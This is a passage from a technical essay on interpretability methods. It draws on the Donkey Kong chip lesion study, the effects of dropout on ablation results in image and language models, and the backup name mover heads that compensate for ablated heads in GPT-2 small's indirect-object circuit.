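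3. Check whether the system gets far enough to draw the game's first frame. If it doesn't, count that game as lost.
4. Repeat with every other transistor.

| Games lost | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

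The 1,565 transistors in the top row are not necessarily idle. The test ended at the first frame, so it would miss a transistor that a game needs only after play begins. It would also miss one that is already on whenever it matters during start-up, because forcing it on changes nothing. Forcing the same transistors *off* might have produced a different list, just as zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results for the same attention head.

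The bottom row is just as hard to interpret. No game can start if the chip can't fetch or decode instructions. A transistor involved in either job could be among the 1,560, and the lesion result would be the same whichever job it was.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

The 186 transistors whose loss stopped only one game look much more informative. In the preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might conclude that such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for their game. They changed this to "uniquely necessary" in the published version, which is more accurate because the experiment measured necessity. In both versions, they warn that the finding is "grossly misleading" if it suggests that the chip contains a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that any program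 can use.

An invented example shows how a part of an adder could affect only one game. The 6502 adds eight-bit numbers with a row of one-bit adders, each of which passes a carry to the next, as people do when they add on paper. Suppose a stuck transistor blocks the carry from the fourth adder to the fifth, whose bit is worth 16. The chip still gets 5 + 6 = 11 right, because that sum doesn't need the carry, but 9 + 8 comes out as 1 instead of 17. If Donkey Kong needs this carry before its first frame and the other two games don't, only Donkey Kong fails.

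A programmer could then take the transistor off the Donkey Kong list by rewriting the game's start-up code to avoid the carry, even though the transistor would still do exactly what it did before. If a fourth game needed the carry, it would also fail without the transistor, which would then no longer look specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording likewise say that their lists are unlikely to generalize to other games.

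The lesions even produce a double dissociation, since some stop Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders and others do the reverse. This implies that the two games rely on partly different transistors, but not that the chip has one module for each game. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* cites a warning by Young and colleagues that single and double dissociations can both be unreliable. The chip is an unusually clear example because engineers know how it works.

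### Necessity and function

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. Its function, as the term is used here, is the operation it performs on its inputs to produce its outputs. An adder's function is to add, whether the chip is running Donkey Kong or a payroll program, but whether the adder is necessary depends on the program, the numbers it receives and how long the researcher observes the chip.

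Jonas and Kording take a demanding test of understanding from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in a 2002 essay whether a biologist could fix a radio. By this test, someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the step between them well enough to build a working replacement. The list of 186 transistors fails the test because it would not help anyone build an adder.

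Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, calling the two things causal relevance and causal role. Ablation can establish that a component is relevant, but several accounts of what it does may fit the same result. They recommend that researchers state what operation they think a component performs, then predict where and when removing it should have an effect, and which later quantities should and should not change. For the blocked carry, the prediction is that sums that need that carry will be 16 too low and all others will be correct. A researcher could test this by reading the adder's output, but not by checking whether Donkey Kong starts.

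Reasoning backwards from a failure to a part is even riskier. According to *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, some researchers assumed after Broca's discovery that anyone with the speech disorder named after him must have damage to Broca's area. But when an ability depends on many areas, we can infer from its loss only that some part of the system has broken. On the chip, a failure of Donkey Kong could come from a lesion to any of at least 1,560 transistors.

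Better measurement would not have prevented these mistakes. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* points out that studies of patients are only quasi-experimental, because a patient may have had other problems before the injury. Jonas and Kording, by contrast, could run the same chip with and without each lesion, and it behaves identically every time. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) later used single-transistor perturbations of the same chip, running the same games, to establish which transistors influence which others, and then used the results to check the answers of algorithms that try to infer causes from recordings. The perturbations were thus good enough to serve as a standard for causal influence, but they don't reveal what a transistor is for.

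Training can't explain the problem either. Nobody trained the chip, so none of its parts learned to compensate for a missing one. Redundancy leads researchers to underrate a part, but here the effect is large and real, and the researcher misunderstands what the part does. Even if a language model had no self-repair, accurately measuring the effects of ablation would therefore not establish what its components do.

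### Objections from neuroscientists

The study divided neuroscientists. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some people at a workshop where Jonas presented the work said they'd had the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison with the brain "provocative, but misleading".

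One of Sejnowski's reasons was that brains have far more redundancy than chips, with circuits that can take over when others fail. This is true, so we can't use the chip to learn how often compensation hides a deficit. But redundancy doesn't make it any safer to infer a function from a deficit.

Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. The 6502 can run any number of programs, so none of its transistors could have been specialized for Donkey Kong. In a brain, he said, "the software is the hardware". Learning changes the circuits themselves, and evolution has shaped brains for particular tasks, such as spotting an angry face. So if a lesion abolishes one ability and spares the rest, the damaged tissue is more likely to have been specialized for that ability than a transistor is to be specialized for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording themselves say that a large mammalian brain is far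 more specialized than the chip. Their experiment shows that a part can be necessary for just one of the behaviours tested without being specialized for it, but it can't show how common this is in brains.

Language models resemble brains in this respect, because training stores what a model learns in its weights. An attention head could specialize in a single task. But the same weights also process every other kind of text, so a head that one task depends on may do something much more general.

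Perhaps a single transistor was also too small a part to remove. Neuroscientists usually lesion whole regions, and removing the console's entire graphics chip would come closer to revealing a function. Jonas and Kording accept that larger lesions might roughly separate functions, but they don't regard locating a function as understanding how the system carries it out. Larger lesions could also mislead, because even the whole adder, which is a sensible unit to study, could look like a Donkey Kong module if only that game happened to need it.

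Neuroscientists also rarely rely on lesions alone. Bell and Bultitude describe a typical sequence in which researchers first show that activity in a region changes with a behaviour and then interfere with the region to see whether the behaviour suffers. Jonas and Kording did try several ways of analysing recordings from the chip, with mixed results:

- Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn. None of the five that the researchers displayed was directly involved in setting that brightness.
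- Granger causality, which asks whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, correctly found that the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where it keeps results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
- A method that summarizes the activity of all the transistors in a few signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but they say little about how the chip processes information.

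Adding recordings to lesions would not necessarily have helped. A transistor that is part of an adder could still be both tuned to brightness and necessary for Donkey Kong, which would satisfy both steps of the usual sequence.

The straw-man complaint still has some force, because Jonas and Kording applied these methods one by one instead of using each result to design the next experiment, as good laboratories do. Li and colleagues, for example, silenced one hemisphere of a mouse's premotor cortex and then both to test rival accounts of how the hemispheres hold a plan, which predicted different results. Jonas and Kording would probably agree, since they write that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, or had it repeat one arithmetic operation. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked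 for one. Jonas similarly told Science News that the field needs more testable theories.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the criticism to AI. It argues that interpretability methods, including activation patching, repeat the neuroscientists' mistake by drawing "correlation maps" of systems whose design nobody specified. This is wrong about activation patching, which is an intervention. Because the researcher chooses the replacement value, patching can reveal more about a part's function than a stuck transistor does. If patching a head shifts the model's preference from "Mary" to "John", the researcher learns something about the information the head carries, but not how the head obtained it or whether the head does the same job in other kinds of text.

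## Networks trained with and without dropout

Comparing networks trained with and without dropout can show whether dropout changes what ablation measures, which lesions in an untrained chip can't. Most such comparisons use image classifiers or small networks trained on artificial tasks. In these, dropout usually reduces the damage from losing a single unit. It seems to do this mainly by spreading information across units. If so, the small effects are accurate measurements. There is much less evidence on language models.

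### Two units that carry the same signal

A small calculation shows how dropout spreads information. Suppose two units in the same layer both output 1, and the network multiplies these outputs by weights *w₁* and *w₂* and adds the results to predict a target of 1. Without dropout, the squared error is (1 − *w₁* − *w₂*)², which is zero whenever the weights sum to 1, so a split of 0.5 and 0.5 is no better than 1 and 0. The starting weights determine the final split because each training step changes both weights by the same amount. For example, weights that start at 0.7 and 0.1 end at 0.8 and 0.2.

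With dropout at rate *p*, each unit outputs 0 with probability *p* and 1/(1 − *p*) otherwise. The sum still averages *w₁* + *w₂*, but it now varies from step to step. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average plus the variance:

E = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + [p/(1 − p)](w₁² + w₂²)

The second term makes uneven splits expensive. A single weight of 1 adds twice as much to it as two weights of 0.5. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the best weights:

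w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + p/(1 − p))

This is 9/19, or about 0.474, at *p* = 0.1, and 1/3 at *p* = 0.5. Dropout forces an even split, which ordinary training only permits. Dropout also makes the second unit useful. At *p* = 0.1, the lowest expected error is 0.1 with one unit and about 0.053 with two.

After training, both units are always on. A researcher who removes them would find these outputs:

| Training | Weights | Both units present | First unit removed | Both removed |
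|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout, one possible result | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| No dropout, another possible result | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dropout, *p* = 0.1 | 0.474 each | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0 |
| Dropout, *p* = 0.5 | 0.333 each | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.1, removing either unit lowers the output by 0.474, and removing both lowers it by 0.947. The single effects add up to the joint effect, as expected under shared coding.

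The ablation results look different if the researcher records only whether the output reaches a pass mark of 0.4. At *p* = 0.1, the intact network passes, and it still passes with either unit removed because the output is 0.474, but it fails with both removed. Each single ablation then shows no effect and the joint ablation shows total failure, although the units behave exactly as before. At *p* = 0.5, removing either unit lowers the output to 0.333, so the network fails and each unit looks essential. Stronger dropout has shrunk the weights and left less margin above the pass mark.

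A classifier's answer counts as correct whenever the correct class has the highest score, however narrow the margin. If removing two units together lowers accuracy by more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone, the reason may therefore be that the combined removals eliminated this margin, rather than that one unit was compensating for the loss of the other.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then removed units, singly and in pairs, from its 20-unit first hidden layer. Removing one pair made the network misread more than half of the sixes it had read correctly when either unit was removed alone. Meyes and colleagues conclude that the two units represented the same features redundantly. That is plausible, and they don't mention using dropout in training, so such redundancy may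 not require it. But they measured accuracy, which can't distinguish shared coding from backup.

The two units in the calculation are in the same layer, so neither can respond when the other is removed, but a unit in a later layer could. During training with dropout, that unit would repeatedly receive input with an earlier unit missing, and correcting for the missing unit would lower the training error. So dropout might also produce backups, which the calculation can't show.

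In theory, dropout could instead make single ablations more trustworthy by reducing interactions between units. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that an interaction among *k* variables survives dropout only if all *k* remain, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a dropout rate of *p* = 0.5, the effect of a single variable survives half of the time, but an interaction among five survives only once in 32 draws on average. Dropout therefore discourages complicated interactions more than simple ones. Single ablations should be more trustworthy if this also holds for hidden units.

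### Removing one unit from an image classifier

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared networks in which dropout removed the same kind of part that they later ablated. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A unit in a convolutional layer is a filter, or channel, that responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the image.

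Zhou and colleagues first removed units one at a time from a network with no dropout in its convolutional layers. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy barely changed because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points. They therefore scored each unit by its largest loss in any single class. More than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer scored above 10 points.

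They then trained another AlexNet with dropout added to that layer, so that every training batch ran with half of its channels missing. Both networks had dropout in two of the fully connected layers, so the comparison shows the effect of adding dropout to one more layer rather than of using it at all. The results were:

- The largest class loss fell greatly for all units in the fifth layer.
- Far fewer of the layer's units were interpretable. To count as interpretable, a unit had to be active in the parts of images that people had labelled with a particular concept, such as a bed.
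- The largest class losses *rose* in the fourth layer, which had no dropout.
- Overall accuracy was 2% lower.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that dropout spread information about particular classes across the whole layer. The count of interpretable units supports this conclusion without relying on ablation. A bed detector would still have responded to beds, and so been counted, even if another unit compensated for its ablation. The layer trained with dropout had far fewer such detectors, so the small ablation effects probably measured each unit's contribution accurately.

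Zhou and colleagues describe the change in the fourth layer as compensation, meaning a change during training rather than a response to ablation. Adding noise to one layer apparently made the units in the neighbouring layer more specialized. Dropout can therefore change the results of ablating a single layer, even when it was applied only to a different layer.

In the network without the added dropout, removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random groups of units had a negligible effect. The same experiment on the network with added dropout would show how widely the information had spread, but Zhou and colleagues report only single-unit ablations for that network.

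*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measured how well a network divides into groups of units with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. On three image datasets, networks trained with dropout divided more cleanly than those trained without it, with almost no overlap between the two sets of results. Dropout might have been expected to blur such groups, because it encourages each unit to draw on many others.

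### Removing many units

To find how many units a network can lose, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues zeroed a growing share of them in random order (*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, 2018). They expected dropout to protect a network only up to the fraction of units removed in training. A network that memorizes its data can withstand dropout by copying information to several units, but training does not push it to make more copies than the dropout rate requires. For example, if two units each hold a copy of a fact, dropout at a rate of 0.1 removes both 1% of the time, while zeroing a random half of the layer removes both about 25% of the time.

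Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks were trained on the true labels and others on randomly shuffled labels, which could only be memorized image by image. Both kinds lost little accuracy on their training images until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels.

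The networks trained on true labels were about equally tolerant of ablation at all three dropout rates. If dropout had been the main source of their tolerance, higher rates should have increased it. Their tolerance may have come more from learning a general rule, which several units can support, than from dropout. This remains uncertain because Morcos and colleagues show no network trained without dropout.

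Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread over the current batch of training examples. In a matched comparison, image classifiers trained with it withstood the removal of units much better than those trained without it, and had units that were less selective for single classes. Batch normalization never removes units, so a network can become tolerant of missing units without having any removed during training.

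The two studies' results on dropout are compatible, although their conclusions sound opposed. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout greatly reduced the damage from losing a unit. Morcos and colleagues concluded that it doesn't prevent over-reliance on single units beyond the dropout rate used in training. But the network in the Places experiment lost only one channel after training with half of its channels missing, which is far inside the range where Morcos and colleagues also found tolerance. Both studies also found that batch normalization made individual units less specific to particular classes.

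Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much removing it hurt the network, and suggested that studying selective units may be misleading. Zhou and colleagues got the same result for overall accuracy, but found that selectivity predicted the damage to individual classes well. Here averaging over classes, rather than redundancy, made important units look unimportant.

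Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, compared a network trained with dropout with one that had none, and used a measure that takes joint ablations into account. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among the members of a team. For a network, it works roughly like this:

1. Put all the units in a random order.
2. Start with none of them active, and switch them on one by one.
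3. Credit each unit with the change in performance when it joins.
4. Repeat with many random orders and average the credits.

In the two-unit example with the pass mark at *p* = 0.1, whichever unit joins first turns failure into a pass and receives all the credit. Each unit joins first half of the time, so both have a Shapley value of 0.5, although removing either one alone shows no effect. Exact calculation becomes impractical in larger networks because the number of subsets doubles with each added unit, so Ghorbani and Zou had to estimate the values from samples.

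Two copies of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 2,976 filters, were trained to label faces as male or female, one of them with a random half of its filters missing at every step. The dropout copy's accuracy was 95.0%, against 98.0% for the other, and its Shapley values were closer to zero. It could lose nearly half of its filters, starting with the least valuable, with little harm. It also withstood the loss of its 30 most valuable filters better than the other copy, but removing them eventually ruined its performance too. A network trained with dropout can therefore still depend on about 1% of its filters. Dropout almost never removes all 30 at once, which may be why it provides so little protection against a targeted ablation.

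Ghorbani and Zou had expected dropout to make filters more independent, but they attribute the greater tolerance to redundancy, which they say dropout presumably encourages. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between independence and redundancy, since either could make a typical filter less important.

Dropout can also interfere with methods that use less computation to find unimportant units. One method ranks units by how much information their activations carry about the right answer and removes the lowest first. In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), this did more harm than removing units at random. The extra harm was mild in a digit classifier trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in one trained with dropout. This was partly because the ranking put most of the first layer at the bottom, especially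 after dropout, so the method was removing one whole layer while the random ablations were spread over two.

### Removing layers and attention heads

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested whether stochastic depth prepares a network for the loss of whole layers. They deleted one block at a time from image classifiers that, like those of Huang and colleagues, had 54 blocks and a running sum. The running sum still carried the signal past the deleted block.

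Even without stochastic depth, deleting almost any block made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution did modest damage. Stochastic depth improved tolerance only slightly, and mostly for those blocks. Removing any single layer from VGG, a conventional classifier with no running sum, reduced its accuracy to chance. The architecture mattered far more than the training noise.

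Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths through the network. A signal can pass through each block or around it, so 54 blocks create 2⁵⁴ possible paths. Deleting one block closes half of them, mostly the long ones, while 81% of the paths that run through ten blocks remain open. Nearly all of the training signal also reached the network's weights through short paths of 5 to 17 blocks. On this account, the network tolerates the deletion because most of the useful paths never included the missing block, and no other part has to compensate for its loss.

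However, when removing one block barely affects a plain network, stochastic depth can't improve the result much. Its benefit might be larger when many blocks are removed at once. Veit and colleagues deleted groups of blocks from the plain network, whose performance fell only slightly after ten deletions and severely after 20, but they compared the two kinds of training only for single deletions. Their result is therefore consistent with the finding by Elhoushi and colleagues that more layer dropout helps a language model withstand skipped layers.

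Transformers also have a running sum, the residual stream. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other single layer barely worsened the model's predictions. A researcher who ranked layers by this test would conclude that nearly all of them are unimportant, but they can't be unimportant as a group.

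Researchers who study transformers more often ablate attention heads, and ordinary dropout almost never removes a whole head. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) describes a variant that removes entire heads at random, at a high rate near the beginning and end of training and a lower rate in between. It is meant to stop a few heads from dominating the rest, which tends to happen very early in training. Transformers trained this way kept more of their performance after the researchers pruned a relatively large number of heads. Spreading the work over more heads would explain this without any self-repair. Testing for self-repair would require measuring whether the remaining heads changed their contributions after the pruning.

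### Fewer features, each in more units

Besides removing parts of networks, researchers have looked for redundancy directly in the activations of intact ones. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network as a noisy communication channel in which each dropout layer erases a fraction *D* of the units. If the network stores information without redundancy, each dropout layer loses a fraction *D* of what is left, so (1 − *D*)ᴺ remains after *N* layers. With redundancy, the network can restore the damaged signal at each layer and reliably carry a share of 1 − *D* through all of them. For ten layers and a dropout rate of 0.1, the share is 90% with redundancy and 35% without it.

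To gain this protection, the network has to represent each input across several units, which makes it harder to give each unit a single meaning. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Ablating one may slightly damage many abilities at once, so the researcher learns little about what it does for any of them.

Marshall and Kirchner looked for this redundancy in networks that compress and reconstruct images. They measured how a layer's activations vary over many images and sorted the directions of variation from largest to smallest. If units largely duplicate each other, a few directions account for most of the variation. The two units in the calculation above are the extreme case, since they always rise and fall together. With more dropout, the variation became more concentrated in the top few directions, as the theory predicts.

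They didn't ablate any units, so they found signs of redundancy but didn't show that it protects the network. Concentrated variation could also arise if dropout leaves a network with less information to represent. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues found evidence for this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (December 2025).

They counted a layer's features, meaning the separate patterns that it represents. A layer can hold more features than it has units if their patterns overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. To find the features, Bereska and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They then calculated each pattern's share *pᵢ* of the total activation and combined the shares into an effective number of features, *F*:

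F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four patterns with equal shares give *F* = 4. If one pattern has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, *F* is only about 1.2, because rarely used patterns add little to it.

Bereska and colleagues used dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 to train networks to judge whether small groups of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The effective number of features fell steadily as the dropout rate rose, by up to half. They propose that each feature needs several units to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network discards the least useful ones. Narrow networks lost more features than wide ones, as this explanation predicts.

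They call the finding preliminary, and they did not test their proposed explanation by removing units. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have represented fewer features just because they had learned less. An informal blog post, *Superposition and Dropout*, offers some evidence against that. Its author trained tiny networks to compress five features into two units. Networks without dropout learned to represent all five when the features were rarely present, but networks with dropout never did. The author also stopped training a network without dropout when it performed as well as one with dropout, and the network without dropout still showed much more superposition. Poor performance alone therefore didn't explain the difference, at least in these toy networks. However, when features were common and differed in importance, dropout slightly increased superposition.

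If the account by Bereska and colleagues is right, ablation can have small effects in a network trained with dropout for two separate reasons. The network represents fewer features, and it represents the remaining ones redundantly, so each depends less on any one unit.

### Language models pretrained with and without dropout

Developers of large language models had mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining before anyone tested that decision thoroughly. Liu and colleagues tested it by pretraining BERT, which fills in hidden words, both without dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.1. They did the same with two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next token, using a rate of 0.3. They trained each model for only one pass through its data.

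The models trained without dropout predicted text better. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and BERT was better at answering questions about a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger, 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training, which others had recommended to help models learn, was also worse than using none.

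The evidence supports the trend away from dropout only for models that see their data once. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) tested next-token models that train on the same data repeatedly. Dropout at 0.1 or 0.3 in the MLPs substantially improved their predictions on new text and their scores on two benchmarks, while 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers kept performance on new text from getting worse but didn't significantly improve the benchmark scores. If developers run short of new text and repeat more of what they have, they may bring dropout back, and its effect on ablation would matter for their models again.

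Liu and colleagues also tried to find out how dropout affects the storage of facts, by changing facts in their BERT models. They swapped the answers within a type of fact, as if exchanging the capitals of two countries, and checked whether the edited model gave the new answer when they phrased the prompt differently. They used two editing methods:

- MEND changes the model's weights. It trains a helper network to turn the usual training signal for a new fact into a more precise change that leaves other facts alone.
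- ReFT leaves the weights as they are and learns to adjust a small part of the model's internal activations while it runs.

After enough training, MEND succeeded significantly more often in the model without dropout. ReFT worked about equally well in both.

The result with MEND fits the hypothesis of Liu and colleagues that dropout leaves a model with several copies of a fact, because an edit to one copy would leave the others in place. Ablating one copy would also leave the others, so a researcher could miss where the model stores the fact. But Liu and colleagues didn't locate any copies, and they chose not to trace facts by interfering with activations because they considered such methods unreliable for this purpose. MEND might instead work better on models trained without dropout because those models are better overall, or because their training signals are easier to turn into edits. The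 result with ReFT doesn't settle the question, since Liu and colleagues suggest that ReFT is less affected by how widely the model spreads its knowledge.

### The missing test of self-repair

No published study appears to have measured self-repair itself in language models that differ only in dropout. McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but nobody has shown whether dropout increases it, or by how much.

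Such a study could use the pretrained models and code that Liu and colleagues released. It could measure self-repair as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* does, by comparing each attention head's direct effect on the logit with the drop in the logit when that head is ablated. Suppose a head's direct effect is 2.0 in both models of a matched pair. If ablating it lowers the logit by 1.2 in the model trained without dropout and by 0.6 in the model trained with it, later parts of the network have offset 40% of the lost direct effect in the first model and 70% in the second. A similar difference across many heads and texts would show that dropout increases self-repair.

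Looking at direct effects as well as losses would separate the possible outcomes:

| What dropout adds | Direct effect of a typical important head | Ablation loss as a share of direct effect | Joint ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared coding across heads | Smaller | Unchanged | Loss equals the sum of the single losses |
| Backup heads | About the same | Smaller | Loss exceeds the sum |
| Neither | About the same | Unchanged | No change |

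These predictions assume that the researcher measures a score such as a logit. If the researcher measured accuracy instead, the pass-mark problem would make shared coding look like backup. To tell backup from opposition, the researcher would also need to record what the later heads contribute before and after the ablation.

Zeroed activations are routine for a model trained with dropout but may be unusual for one trained without it, so zero ablation could do extra damage to the model without dropout and make the dropout model look better at repair. Resample ablation would be fairer because it gives both models values that the head normally produces.

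A study of dropout in language models would need several training runs at each dropout rate, because networks can differ in how well they tolerate ablation for other reasons. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 image classifiers with the same architecture and data, varying only the learning rate and random factors such as the starting weights. The classifiers that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than those that did worst. Since dropout makes language models worse at predicting text, the study would also need to compare models both at the same level of performance and after the same amount of training.

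Ordinary dropout might not affect how a model responds to losing a whole head, so the study should also include models trained with whole-head and whole-layer dropout. If only those models showed more self-repair, dropout would have to remove the same kind of component as the researcher to have this effect. If no form of dropout increased self-repair, the cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the residual stream or in what the models learn from text.

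## Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small chooses the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found three attention heads that supplied it. When they removed all three, the model still favoured the right name almost as strongly. They proposed that dropout had made the model robust to the loss of its parts. Dropout is at best a partial explanation, because it removed scattered numbers during GPT-2's training rather than whole heads, and because much of the compensation came from heads that had been reducing the model's preference for the right name before the removal.

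### Choosing between two names

The task is called indirect object identification because the right name belongs to the recipient, such as Mary in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

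An attention head gives a weight to every token up to the current one, with the weights adding up to 1, and carries forward a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion. A head "attends to" a token if it gives that token a large weight. Wang and colleagues found a circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform a task, that used 26 of the model's 144 heads. It has three main stages:

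1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the final "to", four heads pick up this information and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Also at "to", three name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

The model selects a name before the third stage. Wang and colleagues took the outputs of the four steering heads from a version of the sentence in which Mary was the giver and patched them into the original. The logit difference went from 3.55 in favor of "Mary" to 3.16 in favor of "John". The name movers only have to copy the name selected by the earlier heads, which is a fairly simple task for another head to take over.

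### How the name movers stood out

To find the heads that supply the name, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that comes close to measuring a direct effect:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Rerun the original sentence with one head's output replaced by its value from the other sentence. Keep every other head at its original value, but let the MLPs respond.
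3. Record the change in the logit difference, then repeat with the next head.

Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, known as the name movers, caused the largest drops. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.) They gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues also used the heads' parameters to calculate what each would output if it attended to one name alone. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits rose most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

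Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so they were lowering it in the intact model. These negative heads also attended to "Mary", but they reduced its logit.

### Removing all three name movers

Wang and colleagues suspected they had missed other heads that did the same job as the three name movers, so they replaced the outputs of all three with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. Path patching had just identified the three heads as the strongest direct contributors to the right answer, but anyone who relied on the ablation alone would conclude that they hardly mattered.

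They then repeated the path patching in the damaged model. Both negative heads now suppressed the correct name less, and 10.7 even promoted it. Several heads that had contributed a little before were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues called eight of these heads "backup name mover heads". They chose every head with an effect above 2% that didn't already belong to another group, a criterion they describe as arbitrary.

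The eight had behaved in quite different ways before the removal:

| Heads | Attention in the intact model | Name copied |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Similar to the name movers | Mostly "Mary" |
| 10.2, 11.9 | "Mary" and the first "John" equally | Both |
| 11.2 | More to the first "John" | Mostly "John" |
| 9.7 | The second "John" | Unclear |

(On head 9.7, the main text of the paper describes copying "John", while an appendix describes an output with the opposite sign.)

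Half of the backup heads were therefore already performing a weaker version of the name movers' function, which is closer to shared coding than to a dormant backup. Head 11.2 looks more like a true backup, since it mostly copied the wrong name in the intact model but promoted the right one after the removal.

The order of the layers also limits which heads could have responded. All the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them adds to it, so the loss of 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 can't have changed the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. Their measured effect on the logits could still change, but only because later MLPs or the final normalization treated the same output differently. The four backup heads in layer 10 could respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 could respond to the loss of all three.

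Wang and colleagues also removed name movers and backups together, in a version of the model where every head outside the circuit was already replaced by its average. The logit difference was 2.11 with the three name movers gone, and removing six of the backup heads one by one lowered it to 0.81. Removing head 11.2 caused the largest drop, 0.42. The order of removal also mattered. Removing head 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. These figures describe the isolated circuit rather than the whole model.

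### Circuits that leave out the backups

Backup heads also make it hard to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues measured a circuit's faithfulness by how closely its logit difference matched the whole model's. A simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative heads came within 0.1 of the model, while the full circuit was 0.46 too low, so the test gave no sign that leaving out the backup heads did any harm.

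They therefore added a second test, completeness, which checks that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model makes both worse by the same amount. The simpler circuit did badly, because the whole model could compensate for losses that the circuit could not. The full circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or whole groups, such as the name movers. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, 87% of the original logit difference. They could not explain most of these sets, so the eight backup heads probably aren't the only compensation in the model.

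Ablating MLPs one at a time can also be misleading. Removing any single MLP except the first made little difference to the task, but removing all the later MLPs together left a logit difference of −1.1, which means that the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one.

### Where GPT-2's dropout acts

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that dropout caused the compensation by optimizing the model for "robustness to dysfunctional parts", and called for more work on the cause. Whether their hypothesis is plausible depends on which parts GPT-2's dropout disabled.

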